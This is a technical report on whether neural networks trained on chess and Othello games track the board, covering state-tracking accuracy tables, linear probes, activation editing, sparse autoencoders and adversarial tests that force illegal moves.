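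They also checked that every move in the random games appears in the training data. Both contain the same 1,968 combinations of squares and promotions, but the order of the moves in the random games and the boards they lead to are new.

### The same length, different games

Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks (Mamba-3, SLiCE and a Gated DeltaNet that allows negative eigenvalues), training each at four sizes. The table gives exact-state accuracy, which requires all 75 labels to be correct. The recurrent columns show the range across the three networks.

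| Layers and approximate size | Human games, transformer | Human games, recurrent | Length-matched random, transformer | Length-matched random, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 million parameters | 26.69% | 41.23–51.97% | 12.38% | 19.44–26.47% |
| 2 layers, 8 million | 74.44% | 96.57–99.12% | 39.10% | 74.65–88.43% |
| 4 layers, 18 million | 99.86% | 99.85–99.94% | 92.51% | 94.40–98.06% |
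| 6 layers, 40 million | 99.96% | 99.95–99.99% | 97.38% | 96.60–99.03% |

The largest transformer got the complete state wrong in 0.04% of positions in human games and 2.62% in random games of the same lengths, a rate about 65 times as high. It made at least one mistake in 39 of the 10,000 human games and in 2,338 of the random ones.

A six-layer transformer can follow nearly every human game from start to finish without an error, which is strong evidence that an ordinary game isn't too long for a transformer to track. The largest general-purpose models have many more layers. Unfamiliar play is enough to cause errors in games of the same length.

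The largest models could handle positions that were not in their training games, as long as the positions came from human games. About 17% of the move sequences in the human test, counting every stage of every game, also occur in the training games, as do about 23% of the positions. When Walker and Lyons excluded the overlapping sequences or the overlapping positions, these models still scored between 99.93% and 99.98%.

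A model might track the board partly by relying on what usually happens in human games. For example, a piece that goes from a1 to d1 around move 15 is almost always a rook. A model could assume this without checking what was on a1, and it would rarely be wrong in human games. It would make more mistakes in random play, where the piece on a1 might well be a queen. Walker and Lyons suggest that larger models may use shortcuts of some kind, but their experiment doesn't identify any.

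### Recurrent networks and transformers

The recurrent networks beat the transformer most clearly at the two smallest sizes. With two layers, all three recurrent networks scored above 96% on human games, while the transformer scored 74%. The theory in the previous section predicts this for a shallow transformer. But the larger models were wider as well as deeper, so we can't attribute the transformer's improvement to depth alone.

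With four layers, the transformer had caught up with the recurrent networks on human games but still trailed all three on length-matched random play. With six layers, it passed SLiCE, scoring 97.38% against 96.60%. The confidence intervals don't overlap, but they account only for the choice of test games, so another training run might produce a different order.

Toshniwal and colleagues had found the opposite in 2021, when an older recurrent network, an LSTM, did worse than their transformer. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results conflict. Walker and Lyons used newer recurrent designs, 50 times as many games as Toshniwal's largest training set, and direct training on the board.

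Walker and Lyons also replaced each recurrent network with a version that has a less flexible update.

| Network with 6 layers | Human games, main and simpler version | Length-matched random, main and simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| SLiCE | 99.95%, 99.33% | 96.60%, 91.26% |
| Mamba-3, replaced by Mamba-2 | 99.99%, 99.88% | 99.03%, 95.80% |
| Gated DeltaNet, without negative eigenvalues | 99.96%, 99.95% | 98.71%, 98.87% |

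The changes hardly matter on human games, but on random games the simpler versions of SLiCE and Mamba make two to five times as many errors as the full versions. The simpler SLiCE is also a smaller network, but size doesn't explain its result, because a full version with 18.6 million parameters scores 94.40%, while a simpler one with 27.2 million scores 91.26%.

Negative eigenvalues helped Gated DeltaNet at the three smaller sizes but not at the largest. The two-layer model's accuracy on length-matched random games was 88.43% with them and 80.38% without. The theory about flexible updates therefore predicts most of these results, but a large enough network can apparently track a game of normal length in another way.

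### Much longer games

The full random games are much harder. The largest transformer scored 72.93% on them, SLiCE 73.46%, Mamba-3 81.13% and Gated DeltaNet 61.19%. Gated DeltaNet had the lowest score of the four, although it came second on the length-matched games. Walker and Lyons break down the accuracy of these six-layer models by how far into the game each position occurs.

| Plies into a random game | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
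|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 100.00% | 99.98% |
| 80–100 | 89.75% | 86.50% | 96.01% | 95.07% |
| 160–180 | 79.95% | 80.17% | 88.99% | 86.80% |
| 240–260 | 72.82% | 82.01% | 88.26% | 13.23% |
| 320–340 | 37.61% | 34.53% | 46.44% | 1.25% |
| 400–420 | 0.04% | 14.34% | 20.74% | 0.00% |
| 500–520 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Gated DeltaNet's sudden drop between plies 180 and 240 comes mostly from errors in the move count rather than in the board position. The 75 labels include FEN's two counters, and one wrong counter makes the whole state wrong. People very rarely play 120 moves in a game, so a model gets little training in predicting move numbers that high.

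A separate breakdown of the same models' accuracy on the full random games shows how much the counters matter.

| Network with 6 layers | Pieces on all 64 squares | Pieces, side to move, castling and *en passant* | Both counters | All 75 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 81.25% | 81.10% | 84.85% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE | 84.97% | 84.64% | 84.77% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 | 92.08% | 92.01% | 86.99% | 81.13% |
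| Gated DeltaNet | 87.44% | 87.43% | 65.92% | 61.19% |

The second column matches this report's definition of the board state, which leaves out the counters. Gated DeltaNet moves from last place to second by that measure. The counters can matter for claiming a draw, but they don't affect how the pieces move, so the 61.19% figure greatly overstates how often the network would be wrong about its legal moves.

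The longer games still cause errors on the board. Excluding the counters, the transformer's state was wrong in 18.9% of positions in the full random games, compared with at most 2.6% in the length-matched games, even with the counters included. Length itself probably explains some of the increase, since nearly all the training games were much shorter. But positions in a random game also get stranger as it goes on, and by ply 300 there may be kings in the middle of the board and several promoted knights. The matched test separates unfamiliarity from length, but no test here adds length while keeping the positions equally familiar.

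The errors are often small. Between plies 80 and 100, the transformer had 99.85% of individual labels right but only 89.75% of complete states, which implies that a wrong state contained about 1.1 wrong labels on average. Putting a piece on the wrong square would usually make two labels wrong, one for each square involved, while mistaking a queen for a rook makes only one wrong. The figures therefore fit the difficulty described in the previous section, where a model knows that something moved from b3 to c2 but not what it was. They would also fit a miscounted move number, and Walker and Lyons don't report the components separately for each stage of the game.

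A model that mistook the opponent's queen for a rook could keep playing legally for many moves, until the queen gave check along a diagonal.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses adversarial game sequences, in which moves are chosen to confuse the model, so they can be harder for it than random games.

### Training on boards and training on moves

Walker and Lyons' models had an advantage over language models because, during training, they received the correct contents of all 64 squares after every ply. A model trained on game records receives only the next move, so it learns about the board only insofar as that helps it predict the move. If a bishop sits untouched in a corner for 30 moves, a model trained on boards is corrected each time it forgets the bishop, but a model trained on moves may not be corrected until the bishop affects play again.

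The near-perfect scores on human games therefore show that a small transformer can learn to track the board when trained only for that, not that GPT or Claude has learned to do so from reading games. Toshniwal's piece labels, a much weaker kind of help, stopped making a difference once the model had 200,000 games. This is some reason to think that moves alone can eventually teach much of what labels do, but the test used only human games, on which Walker and Lyons' models also hardly ever failed.

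## Reading the board from a model's activations

A model trained on move lists never has to print the board, so researchers must examine its activations to learn what it has computed about the position. Probes have recovered nearly the whole board from small chess-only models, and editing the representations that the probes identify changes the models' moves. There is far less evidence for the general-purpose models that most people play against.

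### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model keeps track of what is on the square d4. The researcher runs the model on thousands of games and saves the activations after one layer each time the model is about to predict a move. A chess program then records what is actually on d4 in each position. The square is either empty or holds one of six types of piece in one of two colors, so there are 13 possible answers.

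The probe is a grid of weights, W, that turns the saved activations, A, into 13 probabilities:

P = softmax(A · W)

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, A is a list of 512 numbers, and W has 512 rows and 13 columns, one for each possible answer. Multiplying them gives each answer a score, which is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Training adjusts W until the correct answer usually gets the highest probability, while the language model stays fixed. Every square needs its own W, so reading the whole board at one layer takes 64 probes. Karvonen trained them on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which came from the model's training data.

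A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. A weighted sum is too simple to work out a position from a list of moves, because the effect of each move depends on the moves before it. If the probe can read the board, the model must already have done most of that computation.

A probe can get many squares right even if the model hasn't learned to track the board. At least half the squares are always empty, many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game, and even a network with random weights preserves some information about the moves it receives. Researchers therefore train the same probes on an untrained copy of the network. In Karvonen's experiments, these control probes got about 75% of squares right, so only accuracy well above that is evidence that the model learned to track the board.

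Even if a probe recovers the board perfectly, the model may not use that information, so researchers also test whether editing the activations changes the model's moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* reports that in some chess models, the board recovered by probes does not determine the next move.

### From Othello to chess

The method comes from research on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move turns over any line of the opponent's discs trapped between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Discs never move but can change color many times. The game record lists only the squares played, so a reader has to work out who owns each disc.

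In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether the model had memorized games, they chose one of the four possible first moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a second copy on the rest. This copy predicted illegal moves 0.02% of the time in games it could not have seen.

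The linear probes labeled each square as black, white or empty, and were wrong on at least 20% of squares, only slightly better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer was wrong on just 1.7%. Such a probe can do some computing of its own, but the same kind of probe was still wrong on about 25% of squares when it read an untrained network, so the board information had to come mostly from the trained model.

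Li and colleagues then edited the board. They kept the probe fixed and repeatedly adjusted the activations *x*:

x ← x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from a board with one disc flipped, and α sets the size of each step. The edit reduced the average number of errors in the model's top predictions, judged against the legal moves on the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model was not just recalling a game that fit the new board.

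*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labeled. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black. Let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1. A linear probe can only add these values, not multiply them, so it can't recover the color even if the activations contain both.

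Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% with the color labels. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector from the probe to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

These results came from a model trained on random play. Li and colleagues had also trained a model on championship games, but had only about 140,000 of them. That model predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and even the more powerful probes were wrong on more than 9% of squares. It was unclear whether this model had too few games to learn from or whether models don't learn a board from human games at all.

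### Two chess models trained on Lichess games

Karvonen tested this on chess with 16 million human games from Lichess. The two models read PGN text one character at a time, so a move like Nf3 takes three tokens. They predict the next character and never receive the board or the rules. Building on Nanda's discovery, Karvonen trained separate sets of probes for positions with White to move and with Black to move.

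| Model | Legal moves | Squares read correctly | Squares, untrained network | Layer with the best board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 25 million parameters | 99.6% | 99.1% | 75.0% | 6 |
| 16 layers, 50 million parameters | 99.8% | 99.6% | 74.7% | 12 |

Karvonen's sampled games were all new by the tenth turn, so the model had no recorded game to copy when choosing legal moves. The probes show that it had a nearly complete board to work from. A model can therefore learn the board from ordinary human games, without the direct training on boards that Walker and Lyons gave their models.

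These models read SAN, where the hard part is working out which square a piece has left. They seem to manage it, because the probes identify empty squares about as reliably as anything else. The probes are least accurate on the opponent's king, queen and rooks. For the 16-layer model, the F1 scores for these pieces, which combine precision and recall, are 0.983, 0.986 and 0.987, compared with 0.997 for the player's own king. Each side always has exactly one king, so a score of 0.983 means the probe misplaces the opponent's king in very roughly one position in 60. If the model itself makes these mistakes, it will sometimes miss a check, which was one of the two kinds of illegal move that remained in Toshniwal's models after training on 200,000 games.

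The deeper model needed twice as many layers to reach its most accurate board. If tracking a normal game took a fixed number of layers, both models should have finished at about the same depth. Instead, they seem to have spread the work over whatever layers they had. Depth may still have helped a little, since the deeper model's board was more accurate. The steps of the calculation were still unknown when Mei proposed an algorithm for them in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*.

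### From squares to whole boards

An accuracy of 99.6% per square sounds close to perfect, but a board has 64 squares. If errors were independent, the share of boards with every square right would be

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77

or about 77%. For the smaller model, 0.991⁶⁴ gives only 56%.

Errors are probably not independent, because a misplaced piece usually makes two squares wrong. At 99.6% accuracy per square, an average board has 64 × 0.004 = 0.256 wrong squares. If errors always came in pairs, about 13% of boards would contain a mistake. The worst case is that no board has more than one error, which would make 26% of boards wrong. The larger model's probes therefore get at least 74% of whole boards right, and the 77% estimate, which assumes independent errors, is near the bottom of the possible range.

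Treating label errors as independent works fairly well for the six-layer transformer that Walker and Lyons trained. Its accuracy per label was 99.85% between plies 80 and 100 of random games. With independent errors, 89.4% of states would be fully correct, and the actual figure was 89.75%.

Up to a quarter of the larger model's boards may contain a mistake, but 99.8% of its moves are legal. Many of the mistakes may involve pieces irrelevant to the chosen move. Others may come from the probe, because a model can encode a fact in a way that a weighted sum can't recover.

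A second team's results suggest that the probe causes many of the errors in the boards it reads. For *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer model on 94 million Lichess games in UCI notation. The model recommended legal moves 99.9% of the time, but their best probes read only about 95% of squares correctly, and so got more than three squares wrong on an average board. A model that had so many squares wrong could hardly choose legal moves so reliably. The probes' task was harder than in Karvonen's work, because they labeled pieces white or black regardless of whose turn it was. They also read some activations halfway through a move, when the text gave a piece's starting square but not yet its destination.

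### Deleting a piece

Karvonen tested whether the larger and smaller models use their boards by removing a piece. The procedure starts with the move that the model prefers, such as a pawn move from c2 to c3. The c2 probe contains a list of 512 weights for "my pawn", which is a direction in the space of activations. Karvonen subtracted a multiple of it:

x′ = x − α · p

where *p* is the direction and α sets the strength. The text of the game stayed the same, so the move list still implied a pawn on c2. Karvonen then sampled five new moves and checked them against a board without the pawn.

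Across 5,000 positions, only 40.5% of the 16-layer model's moves were legal on the altered board without the edit, mostly because the model often chose moves for the missing piece. The edit raised the legal-move rate to 92.0%, and raised the 8-layer model's rate from 41.0% to 90.4%. When Karvonen tuned the edit's strength separately for each position, the rate reached about 98%, but this is an upper limit because the tuning depended on which of the resulting moves were legal.

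The edits did more than remove one piece. Deleting the c2 pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's reading. In the larger model, the share of moves that were legal on the original board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%. Some of that fall shows that the edit worked, because with the c2 pawn gone, for example, the queen can move to c2, which is illegal on the original board. But about 8% of the moves were also illegal on the altered board.

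The effect of an edit depends heavily on the layer. In the 8-layer model, 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board after an edit at a single middle layer. Editing the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than no edit, probably because the move was already determined by then. Editing the first layer gave 7.7%, much worse than no edit.

Davis and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment with their own model. Instead of sampling moves, they measured the total probability on legal moves, which rose from 41.0% to 88.8% on the altered board. They also tried adding random vectors of the same length as the probe's. The model's first choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time with a random vector and 0.05% of the time with the probe's, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit and not just on disturbing the network.

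They could also move pieces by editing the model's activations. After 1. e4 d5, their model gave a 75.8% probability to capturing the pawn on d5. They then edited the activations to move Black's advanced pawn to e5, where it blocks White's pawn on e4. After the edit, the model gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the one on d2.

These experiments make it very hard to argue that such models play from surface patterns alone. They are weaker evidence about any particular fact on the board, because a direction in the activations can encode more than the fact it is labeled with. For example, *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* finds a direction for pinned pieces in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. Shifting the activations along this direction changes the model's evaluations, but control experiments make it less certain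 that pins are the reason.

### Weak play after a random start

The models also estimate how good the players are. Karvonen trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time for the 16-layer model and 69.3% of the time for an untrained network.

To change the estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players. He added the difference to the model's activations as a "high skill" vector. The models played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. Some games began normally and others after 20 random moves. Draws counted as half a win.

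| Model and start | No change | High skill added | High skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The random start cut the larger model's win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%. The high-skill vector brought it back up to 43.2%, even though the vector contains no information about the position. The model therefore already had at least some of the ability to play these unfamiliar positions.

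Karvonen suggests that the model takes 20 random moves as evidence of weak players and then predicts what weak players would do. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 random-start games as low skill. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe was trained on human games and could output only two labels. The better evidence is that the same vector added only 2.7 percentage points from a normal start but 26.5 after a random one.

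Each model recovered about half of its lost win rate. The remaining loss might be due to errors in tracking the board, poor judgment in unfamiliar positions, or an imperfect vector. Random positions may also make games more even, but that would move a win rate of 69.6% toward 50%, not down to 16.7%.

Imitation could therefore explain much of the weak play that other researchers attribute to unfamiliar positions. Pleiss and colleagues also used 20 random plies to build their middle group, and although their models saw only the resulting board, such a board looks like it came from a game between beginners. Imitation explains illegal moves less convincingly, and Karvonen measured only wins here and did not compare legal-move rates before and after the random start.

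### Board facts without labels

A probe can find only what a researcher trains it to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of directions, without being told what any of them mean:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each *d* is a direction, or feature, each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present, and *b* is a constant. Training penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, so only a few *f* values are above zero for any position.

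In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on a chess model and as many on an Othello model. One chess feature was active when the player to move had a knight on f3, and another when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. To see how much of the board such features contain, they rebuilt positions using only the features that indicated a particular piece on a particular square with at least 95% precision. The rebuilt boards had an F1 score of 0.85. Linear probes scored 0.98, and autoencoders trained on a network with random weights scored 0.01.

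The score of 0.01 shows that random weights provide almost none of the board facts, so the model learned them in training, and autoencoders can find them without labels. But the autoencoder features miss much of what linear probes can read. Davis and colleagues had even less success with them. When they deleted pieces using directions taken from autoencoders, the probability the model gave to legal moves barely rose above the 41% they measured without an edit.

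### Inside general-purpose models

Very few published studies read a board from the activations of models trained on broad text. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (Modenbach, 2026) appears to contain the only direct readings of a chess board. Modenbach gave PGN records to two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, without training either on chess. The probes were 737 yes-or-no classifiers with labels such as "my knight is on f3".

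The median probe was right 96.6% of the time for Qwen and 88.7% for Mistral, and the worst was right 82.5% and 76.0% of the time, respectively. The games were made of random legal moves, so familiar openings can't explain much of this accuracy. Both models' activations clearly carry information about where the pieces are.

These percentages are not comparable with Karvonen's 99.6%. Modenbach chose positions so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common for each label, whereas in real games almost every answer is "no". Suppose a knight stands on a2 in 10 of 1,000 positions, and the probe is right 96.6% of the time whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". It will detect nearly all 10 knights, but it will also give a "yes" in about 34 of the other 990 positions, so more than three-quarters of its "yes" answers will be wrong. The probe results are good evidence that the models represent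 some information about the board, but they don't establish that either model represents the board accurately.

A sample answer in Modenbach's paper suggests how such a board might go wrong. After 18 moves of a random game, the model listed the pieces before recommending a move. It put White's knight on both b7 and d6, although the knight had just moved from d6 to b7. It also put one bishop on both e5 and its earlier square, b2, and included black pawns on b5 and d6 that White had already captured. We would expect this mistake from a model that records each arrival given in SAN but doesn't clear the square the piece left. The model recommended moving a pawn to b5, which was legal despite these errors.

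Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recovered Othello boards from seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They first trained the models to predict Othello moves, so the result shows what these architectures can learn from a game, not what they learn from ordinary text.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) examines a language model that reasons about chess by feeding its own activations back in as input instead of writing words. A tool that reports which words an activation vector is likely to produce found the same pattern regardless of the board. The paper cautions that the model had never trained on this kind of input. The tool also detects only words, so it could miss a board encoded in a form that a linear probe would find.

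### How the board holds up in longer games

There don't seem to be any published figures for the accuracy of chess probes by move number, although a decline over the game would explain illegal moves around move 30. Karvonen's 99.6% is an average over whole games, so accuracy could still decline within them. The average would be the same if the probes were wrong on 0.1% of squares in the first half of the positions and 0.7% in the second. If errors were independent, the probes would then get every square right in 94% of positions in the first half and 64% in the second.

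In Othello, the board read from a model's activations becomes less accurate toward the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the midpoint, their model often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They couldn't tell whether the model had stopped needing an exact board or had trouble computing one. Late in an Othello game, unlike in chess, most of the board is full and many of the remaining squares are legal moves, so a model can easily find a shortcut to the legal moves that doesn't require the exact board.

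Li and colleagues sorted squares by how long they had been in their current state. Probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had not changed for some time, but not for too long, a pattern Li and colleagues interpret as forgetting. The chess equivalent would be a bishop that has sat in a corner for 30 moves, but nobody has reported the same test for chess.

Game length also affects the editing experiments. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found that Othello models used their linear board representation only in certain layers and at certain game lengths. In chess, Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, report that edits should get exponentially weaker as the input gets longer, or the model's output stops making sense. The deletions by Davis and colleagues went no further than the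 35th token of a game, which is only about the ninth move at two tokens per ply.

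## Testing whether the internal board is sound and used

Karvonen's probes read nearly the whole board from two chess models, and deleting a piece from this internal board changed the models' moves. But the positions came from human games like those in the training data, so the internal board could still be wrong in legal games that people rarely play. A model could also represent the board correctly but choose some of its moves without using it.

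### Two routes to the same board

The doubt about unusual games goes back to *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which showed that legal moves can be very weak evidence that a model has an internal board. Its example is a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the game and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column becomes illegal only when it fills up.

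Two different boards can allow the same moves for many turns before a sequence comes up that is legal on one and illegal on the other, so Vafa and colleagues compare long continuations instead of single moves. Their compression test takes two move lists, s₁ and s₂, that lead to the same board, and samples 30 continuations of the game from the model after s₁. The model accepts a continuation x₁x₂…xₖ after s₂ if

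p(xⱼ | s₂ x₁ … xⱼ₋₁) > 0.01 for every j

which means that it gives every move in turn a probability above 1%. The same board allows the same continuations, so the model passes only if it accepts all 30. A distinction test uses two different boards. Its precision is the share of the differences the model makes between them that are real, and its recall is the share of the real differences that the model makes.

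Vafa and colleagues ran both tests on the two Othello models from Li and colleagues, one trained on random legal play and the other on championship games.

| Othello model | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 2% | 14% |
| Championship games | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| Random legal play | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The championship model's score of zero on the compression test probably overstates the problem. In random play, all legal moves are about equally likely, so their probabilities are usually far above 1%, and those of illegal moves are far below it. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so a model trained on their games will give many legal moves probabilities near 1%, where a small change can push one below the cutoff. If that happened on one move in 100, a model would accept all 30 continuations of 30 moves each on only about one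 board in 8,000.

Another experiment measures only whether the games are legal. Vafa and colleagues had each model play out games and replaced some of its moves with either a random legal move or the legal move the model gave the lowest probability. The table gives the share of games that stayed legal to the end.

| Moves replaced | Championship, random | Championship, least likely | Random play, random | Random play, least likely |
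|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 70% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 97% | 99% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 97% |

An Othello game has at most 60 moves, so when 1% of moves are replaced, fewer than half of the games contain any replacement. Yet 34% of the championship model's games failed when the replacements were random. A single unexpected move was usually enough to cause an illegal one later. The championship model had also trained on far fewer games, so the kind of play may not be the only reason for the difference.

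Vafa and colleagues found the same weakness in a model trained on the shortest taxi routes between points in Manhattan. Nearly all of its turns were possible, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other valid ones, only 69% of its routes stayed valid, and when they replaced 10%, only 8% did. The probe's accuracy on ordinary routes therefore did not show how badly the model would handle detours.

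They also gave general-purpose models seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, scoring only 21% on compression.

Davis and colleagues report a more favorable result for chess. In their 12-layer model, the activations for a given board did not depend on the moves that led to it. This can't be entirely true of every chess model, since Karvonen's models estimated the players' strength, which depends on how they reached the position. Still, a model that treated each move list as a separate case would be unlikely to produce Davis and colleagues' result.

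### Local rules in an Othello model

A model that works out the board with many narrow rules, rather than one general procedure, could do well in ordinary play and fail elsewhere. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 LessWrong post by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, reports rules of this kind in an Othello model trained on random legal play.

One neuron in an early layer responds when a player has just placed a disc on a4 while b4 and c4 are already occupied. It then shifts the model's representation of b4, c4 and d4 toward "theirs", the label for discs of the player who just moved. This is correct if b4 and c4 held the other player's discs and d4 held the mover's, because the new disc then traps and flips the discs on b4 and c4. But the neuron responds to whether b4 and c4 are occupied, regardless of who owns the discs, so it sometimes shifts the representation the wrong way and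 later layers have to correct it. The rule also applies only to these squares, so the same pattern one row up needs another rule.

Each rule shifts the reading of a square slightly in one direction, and the sum of these shifts determines the reading. Lin and colleagues saw the readings of individual squares go back and forth in the early layers and mostly settle around layer 5.

The model picks out legal moves in a similar way. A move in Othello is legal if it completes one of 1,036 possible lines of discs, 15 to 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these lines almost perfectly, with an F1 above 0.99. Other neurons respond to the move number, whatever moves the players have made. This is a useful shortcut because some squares, such as the corners, are rarely legal early in the game.

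Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the model also has a more general method. A commenter on the post argued that local rules may be close to the best a transformer of this size can do. The model finishes its board for one move around layer 5, and the early layers can't use that board to work out the next one because each layer reads only what lower layers have computed. The model therefore can't simply update the last board by one move.

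Narrow rules can still combine to produce a reliable board. The random-play model that scored 98% on compression was of the same kind as the one Lin and colleagues analyzed. Random legal games contain a huge variety of patterns and human games contain far fewer, so a model trained on human games could lack rules for the patterns missing from them. That would explain the championship model's failures, but nobody seems to have traced such rules in a chess model.

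*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes each neuron by a logical formula about the board and finds that the neurons for trapping discs are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, according to a summary by Cao, Hindupur and Ba in *From States to Dynamics* (2026). Cao and colleagues also found that the random-play model becomes less reliable late in the game, even though it passes the compression test. The total probability it gave to illegal moves stayed low but rose as the game went on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

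### Playing to force an error

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) brought these questions to chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal game that still has a legal continuation:

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal s where W(s) is not empty

Here s is the list of moves so far, m(s) is the model's choice and W(s) is the set of legal moves. The definition needs no probability threshold, and a model can be sound even if it would never play some legal moves. One counterexample proves a model unsound, so the practical problem is to find one.

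Researchers trained 24 models, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. All had 12 layers and 86 million parameters and read games in UCI notation. Three sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal play. The others were 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase database, 8 million games in which Stockfish played White, and 16 million human games from Lichess. No game was longer than 150 plies.

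The simplest training method was ordinary next-token prediction. A second trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal choices, first over the squares of pieces that could move and then over their destinations. The other two methods each added a linear probe to one of these and trained it together with the model, so the network also had to predict the board position.

To attack a model, a program played legal moves as White, and the model answered with its most likely move. Each game started from one of 1,000 ten-ply openings taken from the model's training data. The attack succeeded if the model made an illegal move or signaled the end of a game that was not over. Balogh and Jelasity later repeated the test on the Lichess models, starting each game with random legal moves instead of an opening from the training data.

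The table shows how often each of the five attacks succeeded against the Lichess model trained by next-token prediction.

| How White chooses among its legal moves | Familiar start, 10 plies | 20 random plies | 40 random plies | 60 random plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model's likeliest illegal reply as probable as possible | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| At random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
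| Plays the model's own favorite move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Plays the move the model finds least likely | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Makes the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |

None of the 24 models was sound, and for most of them at least one attack succeeded nearly every time. Yet this Lichess model made legal moves 99.85% of the time in recorded games it had not seen. That rate is accurate for games like those in training, but it is little evidence of how often the model would make legal moves in other games.

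The strongest attack reads the model's probabilities for illegal replies before every move, which no ordinary opponent can do. It shows that the gaps exist, but not how often a player would run into them. The random opponent gives a better estimate of that frequency. From familiar starts, its games lasted about 50 plies after the opening, or 25 moves by the model. A failure rate of 10.7% over 25 moves is about 0.45% per move, three times the rate in recorded games.

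After 60 random plies, the random opponent succeeded almost five times as often as after the familiar starts, which were only ten plies long. The extra length could explain some of that rise. But 20 random plies more than doubled the rate, and ten extra plies are a small difference for a model trained on games that average 70. Walker and Lyons also found that unfamiliar play alone causes errors in games of equal length.

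### What counted as an error

The Lichess model failed more often when White played the moves the model ranked highest than when White moved at random. Against its top-ranked moves, the model wrongly predicted the end of the game in 21.2% of games and made an illegal move in 3.0%. About 70% of the Lichess training games stop before the rules end them, usually because someone resigns. A model that predicts an early end is imitating those games and may still have the board exactly right, so these errors are not evidence of faulty state tracking.

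Balogh and Jelasity found that most successful attacks overall led to illegal moves. Exceptions included the next-token model trained on 10 million random games. The strongest attack succeeded against it 97.2% of the time, and slightly more than half of those failures were false endings. The model can't have learned to resign, because none of its training games ended in resignation.

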